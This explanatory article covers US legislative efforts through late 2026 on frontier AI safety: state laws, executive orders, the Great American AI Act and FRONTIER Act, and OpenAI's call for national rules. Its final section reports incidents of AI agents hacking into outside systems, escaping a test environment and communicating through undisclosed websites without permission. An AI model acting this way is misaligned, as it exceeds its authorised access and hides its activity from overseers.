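# What Congress did with OpenAI's September 2026 request for national AI safety rules

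## How a bill passes before a Congress ends, and what AI rules existed by mid-2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked the United States Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules for the most capable AI systems before it adjourned. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, set out the request on its website, and OpenAI wrote to a number of congressional offices the same day, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The rules would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. House members had by then drafted their own bills, including the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, and a small group of senators was negotiating another. None of lawmakers' attempts in September advanced. As of 6 December 2026,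 the 119th Congress had not finished its work, so a law was still possible.

OpenAI made its request when Congress had few working days left in 2026, and a bill has to clear several separate steps to pass. By mid-2026, three states had enacted safety laws for frontier developers, while Congress had enacted none. Republicans had tried twice in 2025 to override the states.

### From introduction to signature

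After a member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, it goes to the committee that handles its subject. Most bills get no further because the chair never schedules a markup, the meeting where committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A bill the committee approves still needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders control. Both chambers have to pass the same text, so if their versions differ, negotiators settle on a compromise and each chamber votes again. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

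The House can pass a bill quickly when its leaders want to, because a simple majority both sets the terms of debate and passes the bill. The Senate is slower because its rules set no automatic end to debate, and forcing one takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Republicans held the majority in 2026 but were well short of 60 seats, so an AI bill also needed Democratic votes. Forcing an end to debate also takes days. Senators must wait before voting on the motion, up to 30 hours of further debate can follow, and leaders may have to go through the process twice, first to take up the bill and then to bring it to a final vote.

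Unanimous consent avoids all of this. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill without a recorded vote, and it passes unless a senator objects. Senators use the procedure for uncontroversial business, and sometimes to make an opponent object in public. Budget reconciliation also lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on the budget.

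A measure with no realistic chance of its own floor vote can still become law as part of a must-pass bill, one that Congress treats as unavoidable. The usual examples are the bills that fund the government and the annual defense authorization. *Lame-Duck Congress Returns to Face a Shutdown Deadline and Hegseth Impeachment* (Rosenberg, 2026) noted that Congress has passed the defense authorization for 65 straight years, and lawmakers often add unrelated provisions to it. But the leaders who negotiate a must-pass bill have little reason to accept anything that could cost them votes for the rest of it.

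Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses. Its sponsor must reintroduce it in the next Congress and start over in committee. A Congress ends with a lame-duck session, which *Lame Duck Session Begins* (Henderson, 2026) defines as the period between Election Day and the swearing-in of the next Congress. For the 119th Congress, that period ends on 3 January 2027.

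### The 2026 calendar

Under the 2026 schedule that congressional leaders drew up in November 2025, the House planned to sit through much of September and leave on 1 October, according to Roll Call's *House unveils 2026 calendar as election year nears* (2025). The Senate planned to return from its summer break on 14 September, and both chambers set aside nearly all of October for campaigning, according to Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025). On 3 September 2026, House Republican leaders canceled the last two weeks of September votes and moved the departure date to 17 September, according to NOTUS's *House GOP Leadership Cancels Two Weeks of Votes Ahead of the Midterms*. The Pulse of NH's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026) reports that the change reversed what Speaker Mike Johnson had indicated earlier that week and left only four days of House business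 before the election.

| Date | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August to 4 September 2026 | In session | Summer recess |
| 7 to 11 September | Recess | Summer recess |
| 14 to 17 September | Last four days before the election | In session |
| 21 September to start of October | Canceled | Scheduled to sit |
| Rest of October | Recess | Recess |
| 3 November | Midterm election | Midterm election |
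| 9 November | Lame-duck session begins | Lame-duck session begins |
| 11 December | Government funding runs out | Government funding runs out |
| 17 and 18 December | Planned last day, 17 December | Target adjournment, 18 December |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress takes office | New Congress takes office |

OpenAI's request reached the House six days after its leaders had cut the month short. Any AI bill that was to pass in September had to do so on its own, because there was no funding or defense bill to attach it to. The threat of a shutdown when the fiscal year ends on 30 September normally forces Congress to pass a funding measure around then, but the House had already voted on 1 September to extend funding through 11 December, as Gringlas (2026) reported in *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms*. The short House schedule was also expected to push the defense bill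 past the election, according to Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026), published on the morning of the request.

The December sittings offered more bills that could carry AI rules, and different incentives. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Republicans kept control for the five-week lame-duck schedule described in News From The States' *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (2026). Rodell Mollineau, a Democratic strategist, told Walker (2026) that a party about to take power can often get better terms by waiting. Walker's article, *Republicans' final weeks in power may be consumed by fights*, also counted at least 17 departing senators, some of whom might not turn up for lesser votes. By 30 November Congress had less than three scheduled weeks left. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026)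 quoted a list of pending business from Politico that ranged from the defense bill to college athletics and did not mention AI.

### What bound frontier developers: three state laws

With no federal statute on frontier safety, the binding rules came from the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs through June 2026, found the same four duties across the state laws and bills it examined. A developer must write a safety framework that covers severe harms, publish it with redactions if necessary, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risks it finds. The harms include help with biological or nuclear weapons and large cyberattacks, and the bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

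California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect at the start of 2026. It protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on severity. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before signing SB 53. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a provision known as a "kill switch". CSIS found that none of the newer state bills revived this requirement.

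New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its obligations begin on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close enough to the California law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the two as a single regulatory template.

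Illinois adopted the template in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most accounts, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), date Governor JB Pritzker's signing to 6 July 2026, but the law firm Latham & Watkins dates it to 7 July. Most of the act's obligations apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

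The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Legislators in California and New York had considered compulsory outside review but dropped it. SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the Illinois auditors confirm that a company complies with its own standards. The audit can therefore catch a developer that breaks its commitments, but a developer with weak commitments could pass.

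By the time OpenAI approached Congress, Newsom had signed two more California AI bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. LaCasse gives deadlines of 1 January 2028 for SB 813 and 1 January 2029 for AB 1405. So in the summer of 2026 only SB 53 was in force, with several heavier obligations due over the next two and a half years. A federal law that displaced state rules would have cancelled duties that companies had not yet begun to carry out.

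### Preemption and the two failures of 2025

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject entirely. Both are called preemption. Congress can instead set a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. Supporters of preemption argue that companies, especially start-ups, cannot reasonably comply with 50 different sets of rules. Many state officials answer that they legislated because Congress had not, and that removing their laws without a federal replacement would leave people unprotected.

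The first attempt of 2025 offered no such replacement. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort to put a 10-year ban on state and local AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget package. Because the package moved under reconciliation, the ban needed only a simple majority. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Quinlan (2025) recounted the vote in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* when the idea came back that autumn.

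The proposal to ban enforcement of state AI laws returned in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were looking for support to add it to the annual defense authorization bill. President Trump endorsed the plan and called for a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill", and Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defense. Negotiators left the ban out of the final bill in December.

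Both attempts attached preemption to bills that Congress was determined to pass, and both failed. The 99 to 1 vote is the clearer sign of weak support, because supporters did not need 60 votes that time. Anyone who wanted preemption in 2026 had reason to offer something in exchange, and federal safety requirements were an obvious candidate.

### The executive order of December 2025

The executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), worked through federal agencies because a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list could lose part of their remaining federal broadband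 money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order's last substantive section directed two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, most aspects of data center infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI, and the order left room for further exceptions. The listed exceptions did not include frontier safety laws such as SB 53. The White House released its recommendations in March 2026, and CSIS describes their goal as a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI bills. Illinois still enacted SB 315 four months later.

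### The June 2026 order and voluntary review

The administration began paying more attention to frontier risk in April 2026, when Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only after being "proven safe". The eventual order was much weaker. A May draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners, and the final version cut that to 30 days, according to a Tech Policy Press comparison of the two texts.

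Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The section that sets out this process states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part.

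The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some AI models. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. These agreements were also voluntary. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarized.

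Critics doubted that the new arrangement was voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a review. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the charge in its title. The order's text supports the administration's position that the arrangement is voluntary, but the June directive makes the critics' doubts reasonable.

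### The dispute over the framework's secrecy

That argument was hard to settle because the administration did not publish the framework. Officials finished it around 1 August and went through it with company staff at the White House on 4 August. Outsiders know its contents mostly from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). By their account, it covers closed models, which the public cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. Several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

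Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the document private "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). The White House answered that national security tests could contain classified information, and one official told reporters that even unclassified material was not necessarily for general release, according to TechRadar. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right signed a letter asking for the document to be published, as Semafor first reported.

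The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August, and on 1 September it sued four federal bodies for the framework's text and legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The group objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch built the process without legislation and runs it without congressional oversight. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

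The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's account of that index, reports that the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, in full. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, material that other statutes keep confidential, and internal deliberations. The companies at the August meetings had known its terms for almost three months by the time of the letter.

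## The House bills written before OpenAI's request

While the administration set up voluntary reviews by executive order, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was writing AI legislation with Democrats. He put his name to three proposals between April and July 2026, and the last two would have placed binding duties on frontier developers.

The April proposal was the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which Obernolte introduced with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The two had led the House's bipartisan AI task force, and their package combined more than 20 proposals from both parties, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) lists the package's six parts, which covered standards, research, the government's own use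 of AI, workers and small businesses, AI-enabled crime, and education, but not preemption. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote that the package offered AI companies voluntary standards and testing tools. The bill went to seven committees, and PYMNTS thought it looked like a placeholder for the next Congress.

### Who the Great American AI Act covered

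Obernolte next worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, they released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before introducing a bill. Its first title contained the frontier rules, but much of the draft dealt with education, labor market data, research and cybersecurity.

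The draft defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that had trained or started to train such a model was a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with more than $500 million was a "large frontier developer" and carried most of the duties.

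Those duties concerned catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come about in one of these ways:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
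- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Neither a biased hiring tool nor a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice would meet this definition. Many of the draft's opponents cared most about harms like these.

### What developers had to do

A large developer had one year from enactment to publish a safety framework, which it then had to follow. The framework had to explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it tests for them, and how the results affect its decisions to release the model or use it internally. It also had to cover the security of model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Developers chose their own risk thresholds, although the Commerce Department could issue rules about them. Every frontier developer, large or not, had to publish a report on each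 new model by its release, including the results of any risk assessments.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the texts and showed that most of this came from the state laws. The audit requirements went further than those laws. Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by CAISI, to review it every six months. The IVO would check whether the company complied with the law and with its own framework and safeguards. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, it would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

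Safeguards counted as good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A developer with weak commitments could therefore fail the test, but there is no agreed method for measuring the benefits or the risk. A model with very large expected benefits might also pass despite considerable risk.

The draft would have given IVOs access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It would also have protected them from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection might have encouraged firms to take on new and risky work, but it would have left losing a license as the main penalty for careless auditing.

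Developers had 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to CAISI. The term covered unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and any failure of its risk-mitigation measures. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer had 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

The whistleblower section barred employers from retaliating against employees and contractors who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of federal AI law. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and recover double back pay. Employers could not use contracts or arbitration clauses to take these rights away. But the section might not have protected an employee who reported a danger that broke no law.

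CAISI would have gained a statutory basis, authority to license and discipline IVOs, and authorized funding of $100 million a year for three years. Each violation would have carried a civil penalty of up to $1 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause their cases.

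### Three years of preemption

In exchange, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. They could still apply general laws and regulate AI after its release, including how companies offer and use it. The ban would expire after three years, along with CAISI's new authority, the transparency rules and the audits.

The dates favored developers, who would have had a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, while the preemption clause had no grace period. States would have given up their frontier AI laws for three years in return for about two years of the main federal duties.

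According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office said it expected the draft to displace laws including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, the state's law on watermarking. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call found that the word had no separate meaning in the bill.

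The clause's effect on other state laws was less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum reasoned that a rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a rule that forces changes in how the model is trained or tested before release might not. Courts would have had to decide law by law. The clause was still much narrower than the 10-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025, which would also have blocked state laws on the use of AI.

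### Objections to the draft, and the sponsors' replies

Safety groups liked parts of the federal regime but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because federal rules would limit what states could require instead of setting a minimum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk and supported the use of IVOs, but argued that a national standard should provide at least as much protection as the state laws it preempts.

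Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants rejected the whole draft. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. The draft included provisions for workers, such as 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, but the two leaders did not accept these as a fair exchange for blocking state laws.

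Consumer advocates also objected to the draft. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that the draft gave up present and future state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection and got nothing in return. This overstates the draft's effect, because the draft would have preserved general laws and rules on the use of AI. Her objection is stronger for future state laws that would require safer design before a product's release.

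More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states, of both parties, then signed a letter against preemption, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). On 17 June a coalition of Massachusetts groups asked Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios's *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The next day more than 130 organizations, including Common Cause and the service workers' union SEIU, wrote to congressional leaders, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In their letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they conceded that some provisions were worth having but argued that Congress could pass those on their own merits.

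The most awkward criticism for Trahan came from fellow House Democrats. Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, refused to support the draft the day it was released. Their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Lieu had introduced his own package with Obernolte less than six weeks earlier. But in a July interview that his office posted, he praised Trahan and Obernolte for putting a draft forward.

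Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but complained that its "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. Weaker audit rules might have satisfied NetChoice but would have given the safety groups even less in return for preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan had made their main defense of the draft on the day of its release, in the Bloomberg Government op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that companies build advanced AI in one state and sell it in all 50, so protections should not depend on a person's zip code. They answered the charge that they were shutting states out by saying that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. They also described the draft as the start of a conversation, and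 they later responded more fully to the criticism by rewriting it.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing the draft, the two introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The other sponsors were Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, all of whom had backed the draft. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (BillTrack50, 2026).

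The new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dropped the titles on education, workers and cybersecurity. It is 74 pages long and deals only with frontier models.

| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $50 million | Model above 10²⁶ operations, with no revenue test |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
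| Very large developer | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| Federal supervisor | CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Check on compliance | Licensed IVO, every six months, for large developers | Independent auditor, every year, for large developers |
| Check on adequacy | Same IVO review | Licensed IVO, at least every six months, for very large developers only |
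| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Public registry of developers | None | Large developers and above |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Preemption | State laws specifically regulating model development | State duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting |
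| Expiry | Three years for most frontier rules and for preemption | None |

The spending test changed who was covered. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in development spending would have escaped the large tier in June but fallen into it in July. A company with $600 million in revenue and a cheaper research program would have been in the large tier in June but not in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Franklin praised this approach for sparing smaller companies. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, not lower them, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

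The sponsors also rewrote the definition of a critical safety incident. They added cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. They also removed language that made a failure of risk-mitigation measures an incident by itself. Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that same week as the kind of event that should not stay secret. Such an escape would probably count as loss of control and start the 72-hour clock.

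### How the July bill divided the audits

Under the June version, a single IVO would have checked both whether a developer kept its promises and whether those promises were adequate. The July bill separated these tasks. It requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer is following its own framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but not a federal license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

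Only very large developers must also hire an IVO to judge whether their frameworks are adequate. A company in the middle tier could therefore pass its annual audit with a weak framework, as it could in Illinois. The bill limits this by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for all frameworks within 180 days. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favored leaving detailed judgments to IVOs because technical standards written into a statute would soon go out of date.

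Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it has verified fall short of acceptable safety. The July text added a defense for an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives IVOs a reason to report problems early. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the AI industry.

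### One company's year under the bill

Halden is an invented company that has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past 36 months it has earned $8 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development, which makes it a very large developer. Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for clients a year later. Halden would have to register, publish its framework and hire a compliance auditor by 1 January 2028. It would need an IVO from 1 January 2029, so 2029 would be its first full year under every duty.

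In January 2029 Halden renews its registration, pays a fee and, because it is privately held, names everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. By the end of March it sends the Under Secretary the year's first quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from the models it uses internally. In April it releases a new model and publishes a transparency report no later than the release. It does not need the government's permission to release the model.

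At 9 a.m. on 7 May, Halden's security staff find good reason to believe that an outsider has copied the model's weights. The company has until 9 a.m. on 10 May to report this to the Under Secretary, who may order an extra assessment. If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Halden would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

On 1 June the IVO delivers its regular report to Halden and the Under Secretary, in which it finds the company's security inadequate. Halden has until 15 June to tell the IVO in writing what it will do. If Halden takes until then, the IVO has until 22 June to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is sufficient. By 1 July Halden must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. The next IVO report is due by 1 December.

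In the autumn, Halden reviews its framework, as it must every year, and its compliance auditor delivers a separate report. Halden has 30 days to publish a redacted version. Each day late counts as a new violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so publishing ten days late could cost Halden up to $10 million.

The bill does not directly require Halden to adopt the IVO's recommendations. The listed penalties are for failing to hire an IVO, cooperate with it, respond to it or publish its findings. The Under Secretary would have to set out in regulations when corrective action is mandatory, so the system's strength would depend heavily on those rules.

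### Emergency orders

The July bill added a way to stop a model in a crisis. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary, who can also act without a referral, may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary can issue one without notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison.

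The procedure in the same section would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the government had used export controls against two Anthropic models without such a procedure. The bill would have blocked such a step if officials based it substantially on catastrophic risk, though they might have avoided the limit by giving another reason.

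ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credited the sponsors for this power to halt a model but cautioned that developers would still make the initial decision to release a risky one. Carson called for serious debate in Congress and among the public about whether companies with a strong incentive to release should make that decision.

Much would also depend on the new Commerce office. The June draft authorized $300 million for CAISI over three years, while the July bill authorized no comparable sum for the Under Secretary and provided only for fees to cover registration costs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office" unless the sponsors changed this. Branch's complaint about missing federal staff applies more strongly to the July bill than to the text he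 was criticizing.

### Narrower preemption with no end date

The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their power to regulate companies and people who use AI, their rules to protect minors, and control over their own purchases. California's law on training data summaries, which the June draft would have displaced, appears to survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections are also outside those three areas, and the bill has none of its own.

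The state frontier laws themselves would still be overridden. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. The statutory wording is less clear because it does not define a "new" obligation, and a court might ask whether an existing law qualifies.

Carson also warned that the clause could reach state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. The text partly supports this, because its section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit them to catastrophes. A state that required the developer of a medical AI model to report dangerous errors could face a challenge, even though the federal bill would put no equivalent duty on that developer.

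ARI also objected that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. In Halden's case, the main duties under the New York and Illinois laws were due to begin on the day of enactment, 1 January 2027, but states could no longer have enforced the duties on disclosure, auditing and incidents. The federal system for reporting incidents could have taken until the end of June 2027 to open, and Halden would have owed no federal safety framework until 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That would have closed the gap between state and federal enforcement while preserving the plan for a national standard.

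The rewrite won over some of the draft's critics. *What They're Saying*, a selective collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office, includes several people who had disliked the June version or still wanted changes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the new bill "meaningfully better". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but expected that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

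## What OpenAI asked Congress for on 9 September 2026

By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed a failure during a test, in which its models gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the incident. In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began an inquiry in September.

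*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) recounts an earlier Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. In the spring, agents had also taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known about the German site for weeks without disclosing it. On 9 September, the day of OpenAI's request, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during tests.

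Chris Lehane set out the request in a post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). His reasons were the capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". He did not mention Hugging Face, but one of his proposals, a duty to notify organizations whose systems a model breaks into, closely fits the July incident.

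OpenAI had been lobbying for federal rules since June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings planned that month with the leaders of both parties in the House and with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader (Semafor, *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, already doubted that Congress could pass anything in 2026. "It's June," she told Semafor (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). Altman met lawmakers again on 29 July and told reporters that he supported federal legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). Four days before the request, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company was adding to its policy staff.

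### The five federal requests

Lehane made the federal request in a single sentence, asking for common rules for testing and outside assessment, better cybersecurity, incident-reporting rules, more national preparedness, and shared ways to measure progress toward AI that improves itself. For details, he referred readers to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which OpenAI had published three months earlier and calls its Blueprint.

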